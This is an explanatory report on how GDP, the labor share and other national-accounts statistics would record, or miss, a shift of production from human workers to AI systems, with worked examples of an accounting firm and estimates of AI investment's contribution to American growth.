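# Would standard economic statistics reveal or hide a shift of production to AI systems?

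## What the statistics count, and what losing economic relevance means

Governments use national accounts to measure the size and make-up of an economy. The best-known figure in them is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Related statistics include price indexes, which are used to separate price increases from growth in output; productivity, which is output per hour that people work; and the labor share, which is the fraction of income that people receive for working. Governments use these figures to plan budgets, and central banks consult them when setting interest rates.

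The standard economic statistics all took shape in economies that could not run without human labor. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft contracts and keep books, and they might make it possible for an economy to run without human labor. People might then lose much of their economic importance. Whether the usual statistics would reveal or hide this change depends on what they include and on what "losing importance" means.

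### Value added and the three routes to GDP

The American definitions come from *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook chapter from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the country's accounts. It uses a car to explain the word "final". The price of a new car already covers the tires the carmaker bought, and the price of the tires covers the rubber. Adding up every company's sales would therefore count the tires twice and the rubber three times. In this example, the tires and rubber are intermediate inputs, which are things a producer buys and uses up in making something else. The double counting is large. In 2007, the gross output of American producers, which is roughly their total sales, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

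Statisticians avoid the problem by crediting each producer only with its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other producers. For example, an accounting firm might have sales of $10 million a year and buy $1 million of inputs, such as electricity and software subscriptions. Its value added is $9 million, of which $7 million goes to staff as pay and $2 million stays with the firm as profit. Statisticians call the $2 million operating surplus, which is value added minus pay and production taxes (this example assumes no production taxes).

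Suppose the firm's clients are households that want their tax returns done, and its suppliers buy nothing from anyone else. Three ways of calculating this economy's GDP all give $10 million.

| Route ($ million) | Accounting firm | Its suppliers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: sales minus bought inputs | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 10 |
| Income: pay plus operating surplus | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 10 |
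| Spending: sales to final users | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The totals agree because every sale from one business to another enters once as the seller's revenue and once as the buyer's cost, so it cancels, leaving only sales to final users. The income total matches because operating surplus is defined as whatever value added does not go to staff or the tax office. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, says all three measures "give the same number in a given period". In practice, agencies estimate them from different records and get slightly different answers. BEA publishes the gap between its spending and income totals as the "statistical discrepancy".

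Now suppose the client is a furniture maker that buys the $10 million of accounting and nothing else, and sells $40 million of tables to households. Final spending is $40 million, all of it on tables. Value added is $30 million at the furniture maker, $9 million at the accounting firm and $1 million at the suppliers, which also totals $40 million. The accounting firm contributes the same $9 million as before, but accounting does not appear among the final purchases.

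Three rules about who and what the accounts cover matter for AI. Under the international standard that BEA quotes, production is activity "under the control and responsibility of an institutional unit", which in practice means a business, a household, a government or a nonprofit body. An AI system is none of these, so the accounts attribute its work and any spending it does to whoever runs it. The accounts also count as income only what current production yields. Personal income includes a shareholder's dividends but not a rise in the price of the shares, so someone could grow rich from owning AI companies with little of that gain appearing in personal income. Finally, GDP counts production in the country where it takes place. The output of a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States is all American GDP, including the profit that goes to Japan, and the same would hold for a foreign-owned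 data center.

### Four ways of losing economic relevance

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes a point at which people become "economically superfluous", meaning they make no difference to economic performance. This extreme case is useful, but it combines at least four different things.

People matter as workers when output would fall without their labor, and as receivers of income when they receive the proceeds of production through pay, dividends, rent or government transfers. They matter as buyers when their spending determines what businesses make, and as decision-makers when they choose whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use. The national accounts have entries for pay, personal income and consumer spending, but none for decisions. They include the accounting firm's purchase of $1 million of inputs, but not whether a partner or a program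 picked the supplier.

The four need not go together, most plainly where people do no work but own the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell expects that once robots and computers can replace labor everywhere, the share of income going to their owners will rise to 100 percent. If the owners are human, people as a group still receive all the income and do the buying, although they no longer matter as workers. What happens to any one person depends on what that person owns. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth, by Trammell's figures, and some 42 percent held no stocks as of 2022. Somebody with neither a job nor shares would live on transfers, and could buy things only as long as the transfers continued.

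Losing relevance as a worker need not mean low pay, either. Nordhaus simulates an economy in which machines substitute easily for labor and improve by 10 percent a year. After about 70 years, growth becomes extremely fast, and owners of capital end up with virtually all income. But wages are then also rising faster than ever, at 200 percent a year in year 80, because even a tiny share of such a fast-growing total can be a large sum.

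People can keep their income while losing control over economic decisions. If one AI system invests an heir's fortune and another supplies the household, the heir receives and spends as much as before but decides very little. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which robots become legal persons, earn their own money and become the world's main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of humans stay relevant, as owners of robots. This would require changes in law as well as technology, because a robot's earnings today belong to its owner.

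### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case that people could lose all four roles without any dramatic event. It starts from the premise that the economy serves human wants fairly well, but that nothing in the nature of markets guarantees this. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent for over a century. The paper interprets these figures as describing a system in which people make things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and the customer has money mainly because he or she can also do something useful.

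People steer this system partly on purpose, through strikes, boycotts, donations and choices about where to work. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on influence that nobody exercises deliberately. Businesses have to pay the workers they need, and workers spend that money on what they want, so businesses make it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy without it.

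AI could remove people's influence over the economy in two ways, neither of which requires an AI system to seek power. The first is by replacing their labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know what to calculate. A system that can do most cognitive work would leave people fewer tasks to move to. Wages would then stop being the main way households get money, and households' influence as buyers would also shrink unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. The second way is by taking over decisions. A company that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers may outcompete one that insists on human review, so even managers who would rather keep control have reason to give it up.

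Losing economic relevance can take a milder or a harsher form. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power, and may gain a good deal through ownership of capital or a universal basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the statistics show a rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop supplying goods that only humans need because other customers pay better.

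Kulveit and colleagues say that in the milder form, the economy "might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics", with rapid technical progress and GDP growth masking the change underneath. This is plausible because GDP counts investment in a computing center built to serve other computing centers the same way it counts investment in a hospital. *Creative destruction* (2026) makes a similar point on a small scale. In its experiment, AI-made games outperformed games by amateurs and professionals, but the human makers had enjoyed the work and taken pride in it. The paper notes that a world where AI made the games would look richer in the statistics, since conventional measures would not register the loss of that enjoyment and pride.

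The masking that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies only to headline growth. In the same passage, they describe the labor share of GDP tending toward zero. The labor share is also a traditional metric, and they want agencies to supplement such metrics with new indicators rather than replace them. On their account, someone who also read the income tables would notice this very unusual decline.

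Automation doesn't always lead to that outcome, either. Their one chart of wages rising and then collapsing follows a single scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, as Lydia Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*. That scenario limits how complex useful tasks can get, so machines eventually master them all. In another scenario from the same work, complexity has no limit, and people keep their share of income, at least at first.

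### The case that income data would show it

Many economists would expect a change this large to be hard to miss because, by an accounting identity, all value added is somebody's income. If the accounting firm stops paying its $7 million in wages, the money must turn up as profit, payments to a supplier, or lower prices for clients. Across a whole economy, the loss of wages would be visible on the income side of GDP.

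Growth theory supports this. Trammell observes in a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), that the labor share falls toward zero in every canonical model of automation once automation goes far enough. If machines can do whatever people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do, much as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians. Nordhaus used this idea as a test, calling a rising capital share a "central diagnostic forecast" of runaway, AI-driven growth. In American data up to 2015, he found that capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would not reach 80 percent until around 2100. In his model, growth passes 20 percent a year at that level. His projection is now out of date, but the test still makes sense.

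The economist Brent Neiman recalls finding an earlier decline in labor's share across rich and developing countries alike, generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest. Other economists offered rival explanations, including more expensive housing. Fortune (2026) reported an American labor share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (This is a different series from the one behind the 60 percent above, so the gap between the two figures does not measure a fall.) Growth meanwhile looked healthy, with real GDP, which leaves out price changes, rising at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A low labor share alongside healthy growth is what one would expect from *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it is weak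 evidence for it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the split largely predate the AI boom.

The theory has a gap, which Forethought's essay sets out before arguing that it probably will not matter. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as a concert by human musicians, which robots cannot supply however good they are. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine goods offer up to ten times as much satisfaction, but each extra unit adds less than the last, and prices follow what the last unit adds. If L stays at one, labor receives 9 percent of all spending when there is one unit of machine goods, 52 percent when there are five, and 99 percent when there are ten, because machine goods are by then so plentiful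 that an extra unit is worth almost nothing. The labor share would then be close to its maximum even though machines made all the food, houses and other machines.

Trammell doubts this will happen, because land and other resources will stay scarce too, and because time spent at a human concert is time away from something that may be far more absorbing. The game experiment offers some support. *Creative destruction* reports that labeling games as human-made did not raise what buyers would pay, and neither did knowing that the money would go to the game's maker.

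Even if the income argument holds in full, it covers people much better as workers and earners than as decision-makers. If the partners of the accounting firm let an AI system set prices, choose suppliers and decide whom to hire, and it runs the firm just as they did, every figure in the accounts stays the same, with sales at $10 million, inputs at $1 million, wages at $7 million and profit at $2 million.

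The other difficulty is timing. Diane Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics show a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians must first update their classifications, surveys and even concepts. They compare AI with the steam engine. If anyone had compiled tables of what industries bought and sold at the time, the tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system that connected the two. Revealing that system would have required counts of factories and of the textile workers moving into towns.

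## How work done by AI is entered in GDP

National accounts record transactions, so an AI system's work enters GDP mainly through what somebody pays for it. Under the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard that BEA and its counterparts abroad follow, that payment is credited to whoever runs the AI, because the AI itself cannot count as a producer or an owner.

Suppose a company with no staff runs an AI agent that finds clients, does the clients' bookkeeping, bills them and rents computing time for the next job. The revenue left after the company's purchases counts as operating surplus. In the statistics, the company resembles any other business with few employees and high profits.

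### Who buys the service, and what for

The same AI service can be entered in different parts of the accounts, depending on who buys it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy analysis, describes these entries for the United States and is the source of most of the examples in the table.

| Purchase | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on American GDP |
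|---|---|---|
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | Adds the price |
| A government department runs AI models in a company's cloud | Government spending | Adds the price |
| A foreign company rents computing in an American data center | Exports | Adds the price |
| An AI company trains a new model on rented computers | Investment (research and development) | Adds the cost |
| A cloud company builds a data center and fills it with servers | Investment, minus any imports | Adds only what is made at home |
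| A carmaker pays for AI that helps run its production line | Intermediate input | None of its own |
| A household subscribes to a foreign chatbot | Consumption, minus imports | None |

The carmaker's spending on AI is still part of GDP, but only as part of the price of its cars. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, gives a similar example. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, then sells a custom program for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75, so GDP is $100, and all of it appears as software. The $25 does not include any gain from the code generator letting the company finish the job with fewer paid hours. That gain is in the company's operating surplus, and nobody can separate it from the rest of the profit.

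The code generator counts as an input because its license is short. Software that a business will use for more than a year counts as investment, which is final spending and therefore part of GDP. In another of BEA's examples, a telecommunications company pays $100 for a customer service program with AI built in, which adds $100 of software investment to GDP. If the company's existing staff develop the program instead, there is no sale, but statisticians still add $100 of investment, half as research and half as software, and record the matching income as operating surplus.

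Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how AI spending divides between final buyers and businesses that use AI as an input. They assume that a large share goes to final users, because most companies outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt it. Households can't account for much of that share. Spending data from two banks suggest that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month (Knightley, 2026, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*). With roughly 130 million households, that is around $1 billion a year. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the American industry's revenue from AI services at perhaps $100 billion in 2025. Even if the banks saw only a tenth of household subscriptions, most of that revenue must come from businesses, governments and customers abroad.

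Statistical agencies do not collect data on how much businesses spend on AI as an ordinary running cost, the figure that would matter most for tracking a shift of production to AI. Coyle and Poquiz point out that existing surveys usually record whether a company uses AI but not how much it spends, and that they group AI services with other software.

### The accounting firm replaces its staff

Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier example lays off staff, cutting its annual payroll from $7 million to $2 million, and subscribes to an AI service for $1 million. The AI supplier pays $0.1 million in wages, buys nothing from anyone else and keeps $0.9 million as operating surplus. The effect on GDP depends on the firm's fees and on where the supplier is located.

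| $ million a year | Before | Fees unchanged | Fees cut to 6 | Fees unchanged, foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Old inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI service | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Firm's value added** | **9** | **8** | **4** | **8** |
| Firm's pay | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Firm's operating surplus | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **AI supplier's value added at home** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **0** |
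| **Firm and AI supplier combined** | **9** | **9** | **5** | **8** |
| GDP, including the old suppliers' 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

If clients still pay $10 million for the same tax returns and the AI supplier is American, the combined value added of the firm and the supplier stays at $9 million. The firm's own value added falls by $1 million because it buys that much more from other businesses, and the supplier's value added makes up the difference. Of the $5 million that the staff used to earn, the firm's owners now get $4 million and the AI supplier gets $1 million. The change shows up only in the split between pay and operating surplus.

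The firm might not keep its extra $4 million for long. If rival firms buy the same AI service and undercut it, fees could fall to $6 million, and the firm's profit would return to $2 million. Combined value added is then $5 million, and GDP in current dollars falls from $10 million to $6 million.

The clients now have $4 million a year that they used to spend on accounting. If they spend it on restaurant meals and the restaurants hire the former accountants, GDP in current dollars returns to $10 million, and the clients have the meals as well as the tax returns. But clients who use the money to pay down debt or buy imports create no new sales for domestic producers. The former staff have also lost $5 million of income and will probably cut their spending, which could lower GDP further.

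Real GDP can hold steady even if nobody spends the savings. Suppose the firm prepares 10,000 tax returns a year and cuts its price from $1,000 to $600 each. Its revenue falls from $10 million to $6 million, and the deflator, the price index used to convert dollars into a volume of output, falls from 100 to 60. Dividing $6 million by 0.60 gives real output of $10 million, the same as before, because households still receive 10,000 returns. Real GDP would rise if the former staff, who now produce nothing, found other work.

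This result depends on the price index reflecting the whole fall in prices. If the index dropped only to 80, real GDP would be $7.5 million, and the accounts would show a 25 percent fall in an economy that produced as much as before. This is a real risk for services. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, warn that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result.

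The effect on GDP also depends on who the clients are, because lower accounting fees reduce current-dollar GDP only when the savings reach final buyers as lower prices. If the firm's only client is the furniture maker, which sells $40 million of tables to households, and the price of tables doesn't change, the furniture maker's value added rises from $30 million to $34 million as its accounting bill falls. The accounting firm contributes $4 million, the AI supplier $1 million and the old suppliers $1 million, so GDP stays at $40 million.

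In the last column, the AI supplier is abroad. Households still spend $10 million on accounting, but $1 million of that now pays for foreign work, so GDP is $9 million. Here real GDP falls too, because the country produces less than it did. The loss is small because the AI service is cheap. Real cases would be harder to classify. A foreign company might serve American clients from a data center in Ohio, and Coyle and Poquiz note that the computers that train and run one AI system may be in several countries.

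The type of contract can matter as much as the supplier's location. Suppose the firm bought the AI system outright from an American developer for $1 million, to use for several years. The payment would count as investment instead of an input, so the firm's value added would stay at $10 million. The developer's value added would be $1 million, and GDP in the year of purchase would be $11 million. Replacing the same staff with AI can therefore leave GDP unchanged, reduce it by 10 or 40 percent, or raise it by 10 percent.

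### What the 2025 standard changes

Countries' GDP figures still mostly follow the 2008 version of the SNA. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from Britain's statistics office, notes that this version does not explicitly mention AI, although it treats software and research as assets. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, and the common target for countries to switch is 2029 or 2030. Statistical offices in Europe and other rich countries are already looking for data sources and producing trial estimates, according to ISI (2025), the program of a world statistics congress.

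The new version lists AI as a type of asset. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes it as an "of which" category under computer software, so a country can separate AI programs from other programs when it finds the distinction useful. The category divides an existing total, so by itself it adds nothing to GDP.

The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* explains that national accounts currently include databases but not the raw data in them. The 2025 SNA instead treats data as something people produce, and as an asset if its owner uses it in production for long enough. Most businesses collect data for their own use and never sell it, so it usually has no market price, and statisticians will value it by adding up what it cost to produce.

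The new rules will raise measured GDP even where nobody does anything new. Suppose the accounting firm, before any of the changes above, pays staff a total of $0.2 million a year to organize client records that it will use for years. Under the 2008 rules, their pay is only a cost. Under the new rules, the firm has also produced a $0.2 million asset, so its output rises to $10.2 million and its value added to $9.2 million. Pay is still $7 million, so operating surplus rises to $2.2 million.

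Neither change would reveal much about AI replacing the firm's staff. The new software line covers AI programs that a business owns, while the firm's $1 million subscription would remain an intermediate input within a broad category of computer services. The AI system would still not count as a producer. AI software would be more visible in the accounts of a country that builds its own than in those of a country whose businesses rent the same software by the month.

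### How much AI investment has added to American growth

Investment, especially in data centers and the chips inside them, is the part of AI spending that economists can see most clearly, but they disagree about how much it has added to American growth. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) confirms that the accounts have no line for AI, so economists must choose which broader categories to include in every estimate. Most of the disagreement, however, is about imports.

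The usual formula for GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. It subtracts imports only because the other items include foreign goods, so buying from abroad doesn't in itself reduce GDP. A $3 million server from Mexico adds $3 million to American investment and $3 million to imports, and GDP doesn't change.

Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two-thirds of that. If the rack is imported and the rest is American, the installation adds at most $1.5 million to GDP, and somewhat less in practice because buying land is not production. They estimate that the rack then rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. If households, foreign customers or AI companies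 training new models rent it, the rent adds to GDP every year. If the accounting firm's AI supplier rents it, the rent is only an input. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues expected that sales from new data centers would soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. They assumed that the centers would run at full capacity, that prices would stay the same, and that most of the services would go to final users.

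The highest estimates for 2025 do not subtract imports. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of the year. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, the contribution in the first quarter dropped from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3 points. It was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and averaged around a fifth of growth over the three quarters. When they instead added up the value added of technology industries, the share for the first half of the year was higher, at about 40 percent of growth. That method also counts the services those industries sell, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

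Shares like these can change a lot because total growth is small and BEA keeps revising it. Carpinelli and colleagues used growth rates of −0.6 percent and 3.8 percent for the first two quarters of 2025. Those rates are now 0.1 and 4 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The change raises average growth from 1.6 to about 2 percent, which alone would reduce AI's share by about a fifth.

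Goldman Sachs gave the lowest estimates. In September 2025, its economists put AI's contribution at about 0.1 percentage points of annualized growth (Fortune, 2025). Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, later described the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 as "basically zero" (interview quoted in Gizmodo). He reasoned that most AI equipment is imported, so the amount added under investment is subtracted under net exports (Futurism).

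Morningstar estimates the contribution for 2025 at 0.4 percentage points. It argues that Goldman left out the parts of a data center that are not computing equipment, such as the building, and spending on AI services that the accounts treat as investment. Both objections are sound as accounting. A building in Virginia can't be an import, although some of its materials can, and the work of training a model in America is American research. Morningstar adds that the contribution would have been 0.6 points if BEA had fully measured investment in computing equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues explain how such a shortfall could arise. If statisticians mistake an imported server for an ordinary business input, they leave it out of investment but still subtract the import in full, so GDP comes out too low.

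Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 depend heavily on the imports subtracted. Soto and colleagues count software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Their estimate for that quarter is 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The investment bank TD Securities, cited in TMGM's *US GDP*, starts with a similar 0.7 points from investment but subtracts 1.3 points for imports, including semiconductors, and concludes that AI reduced growth by about 0.6 points.

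| Period | Source | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | over 1 | 0.3 |
| 2025, second quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | – | 0.6 |
| 2025, third quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | – | 0.2 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | Federal Reserve economists, in Axios | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | TD Securities, in TMGM | 0.7 | −0.6 |
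| 2025, full year | Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | – | about 0 |
| 2025, full year | Morningstar | – | 0.4 |
| 2026, first quarter | Federal Reserve economists, in Axios | about 1.2 | 0.73 |

*Contributions to American GDP growth, in percentage points. The definitions of AI or technology investment differ.*

The negative figure is hard to accept, because an imported server neither adds to GDP nor subtracts from it. A result well below zero probably means that TD subtracted some imports whose matching entry was in a category it did not count as AI investment. Chips waiting in a warehouse, for example, count as inventories. The four quarterly figures from Carpinelli and colleagues and from the Federal Reserve economists average about 0.3 points. Their definitions differ, so the average is only a rough check, but it is closer to Morningstar's 0.4 than to zero.

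The contribution has varied a good deal in 2026. In the first quarter, it was 0.73 percentage points after subtracting imports, out of total growth that BEA estimated at 2.1 percent. For the year to the second quarter, Knightley attributes half of growth to technology investment on his broadest definition, 44 percent on a narrower one, and 36 percent after subtracting imports. He puts AI's share of growth for 2026 at about a third.

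Growth in the third quarter was 4.3 percent, up from BEA's first estimate of 3.4 percent. In that first estimate, investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Much of that equipment was imported. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that investment in computers and software added roughly as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, an omission Morningstar also criticizes in Goldman's work, so the net contribution is probably somewhat above zero.

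The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the same quarter, and presents AI investment as holding the economy back. The estimate covers only the import side of the calculation. The article also says companies were hurrying to import equipment before a tariff took effect on December 4. Some of that equipment may have gone into inventories, whose rise was the biggest change from the previous quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

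Price changes also complicate the figures. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, so companies were spending more partly to get the same machines. Contributions to real growth should exclude this price increase, but the result then depends on which price indexes economists apply to imports and to investment.

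None of these calculations estimates how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Baker argues that the boom has drawn construction workers and chips away from other projects, and Morningstar thinks that higher interest rates may have offset some of the boom's effect. By contrast, Knightley estimates that gains in share prices since the release of ChatGPT have led households to spend roughly $144 billion more a year, which the accounts include under ordinary consumer spending.

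Even a perfect estimate of AI investment's contribution to GDP growth would be of limited use for judging whether production is moving from people to AI, because it measures how fast spending on AI capacity is rising. Companies can spend heavily on data centers years before the AI systems in them replace anyone. If that spending later levels off at a trillion dollars a year, its contribution to growth will be zero, however much of the country's work those systems are doing by then.

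## AI output that is free, improved or valued at cost

National accounts record spending on data centers at the price companies pay. The work that AI systems do is harder to value, because much of it has no price or replaces work that statisticians never measured well. Economists have seen these measurement gaps with earlier digital products such as search engines and mobile phones. The gaps usually cause statistics to understate output, and AI could widen them by taking over work that people used to be paid for.

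### Free chatbots

According to Coyle and Poquiz, about 3 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users had its standard paid subscription in May 2025. Household consumption does not include the service the other 97 percent receive, and providing it adds nothing to GDP in any other way. If an AI company rents $1 million of computing from a cloud company to answer free users' questions, the cloud company's value added rises by $1 million. The AI company's value added falls by the same amount because it has bought an input and sold nothing, so GDP does not change.

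The entry depends on who covers the cost, even though users get the same service. If the AI company sold $1 million of advertising to the furniture maker, the advertising would be an intermediate input into tables. If a nonprofit gave away the same chatbot, statisticians would add its running cost to household consumption. They already do this with Wikipedia, whose output they valued at about $0.2 billion in 2011, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

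Free services make measured GDP too low. They make measured growth too low only if the value GDP leaves out grows faster than the rest of the economy. This can happen when a free chatbot replaces something people used to buy. GDP then falls although nobody has lost the service, and UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* describes this as GDP moving in the wrong direction.

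### What people would accept to give up AI

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and several co-authors have proposed a supplement to GDP called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). It adds consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. For a free product, the surplus is its whole value to users.

Researchers estimate the value of a free product by offering people money to go without it for a while. In the original experiments, participants could actually lose access, so they had a reason to answer honestly (Brynjolfsson, 2025). In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) found that counting the gains from Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points.

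Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. They asked about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the probability that someone accepts p dollars is 1/(1 + e^−(a + b ln p)), where a and b are the values that fit best. Half of users accept when a + b ln p equals zero, so the median value is e^(−a/b). To get the average value, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse at each dollar from zero to $500.

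The average value per user was $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying $124.50 by 115.3 million adult users and by 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Consumers worldwide spent only about $14.2 billion on generative AI tools in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly.

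A small group of users accounts for much of this total. In March 2026, 12 percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or about half. The median user wanted only about $11. In figures that Collis, one of the co-authors, presented for an earlier estimate, 44 percent of users would have gone without AI for a month for $1. The question was also hypothetical this time, so nobody who refused $500 actually gave up the money, and some of the refusals may not be serious. But the $500 limit biases the estimate downward, since some people may value the tools at far more.

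Some of the surplus may already be in GDP. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and those who did valued it more. If a consultant values a chatbot because it helps her earn more, GDP already includes her extra earnings. Even if taken at face value, the estimates imply a fairly small correction. The surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2 percent of an American GDP of more than $30 trillion. The method also covers only what people use themselves, so GDP-B would add nothing for work that one AI system did for another.

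### Better service at the same price

When a product improves but its price doesn't change, a price index should record a price cut. Suppose a household pays $240 a year for a chatbot, and next year's version is twice as useful at the same price. The household's measured real consumption of chatbot services, in first-year prices, doubles to $480 with a full quality adjustment but stays at $240 without one. Coyle and Poquiz expect many such cases, because AI systems often improve through user feedback and further training while the subscription price stays the same.

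Statisticians have been slow to make such adjustments before. According to Byrne and colleagues, mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their price had already fallen by about 80 percent. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an estimate that leaving them out overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. By comparison, the paper's own price index for AI output falls by 94 percent a year.

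Services are especially difficult to measure because their unit of output is often unclear. Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, point out that the priced item may be a doctor's appointment or a semester of schooling. If AI helps the doctor reach the right diagnosis more often, each appointment still counts as one unit.

Price indexes can also miss a price drop when the cheaper version comes from a different kind of seller. *AI Dark Output*, by SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that sells data on AI to subscribers, gives the example of a basic will. Its price fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and an AI system can now draft one for about 50 cents. An index of lawyers' fees will not register the drop to 50 cents, because the lawyers who still write wills have not cut their fees to match. The official index for legal services rose about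 4.6-fold between 1987 and September 2024.

Missed quality gains affect GDP much less when businesses are the buyers. Byrne and colleagues show this for computer chips. If chips were better than the statistics showed, chipmakers produced more than recorded, but computer makers also used more than recorded. In a closed economy, the two errors cancel.

The same applies to the accounting firm. After it replaced staff and kept its fees at $10 million, its value added was $8 million and its AI supplier's was $1 million. Suppose the AI service becomes twice as good at the same price, while the firm still prepares 10,000 tax returns of the same quality. Measured in constant prices, the supplier's value added should rise to $2 million. The firm now uses $1 million more of AI input for the same returns, so its own value added should fall to $7 million. The total is $9 million with or without the correction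 for quality.

A missed quality gain can therefore leave GDP correct but understate AI's share of it. In this example, the uncorrected figures count half of the AI supplier's real output as the accounting firm's. GDP would be too low if the AI service went to households or foreign customers, or if the price index missed an improvement in the tax returns' accuracy.

### Work that moves into the home

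When the accounting firm cut its price from $1,000 to $600 a return, a good price index kept real GDP at its old level. No price index can do this if clients stop buying returns.

Suppose 4,000 of the firm's 10,000 clients start doing their taxes at home with a free chatbot. The firm's sales fall to $6 million. A professional return still costs $1,000, so the deflator stays at 100 and real GDP also falls from $10 million to $6 million. All 10,000 returns still get done, but statisticians record only 6,000. If the 4,000 households each paid $240 a year for the chatbot, their payments would add just under $1 million back to GDP. Even if spending on other things brought GDP back to $10 million, GDP would still leave out the returns done at home.

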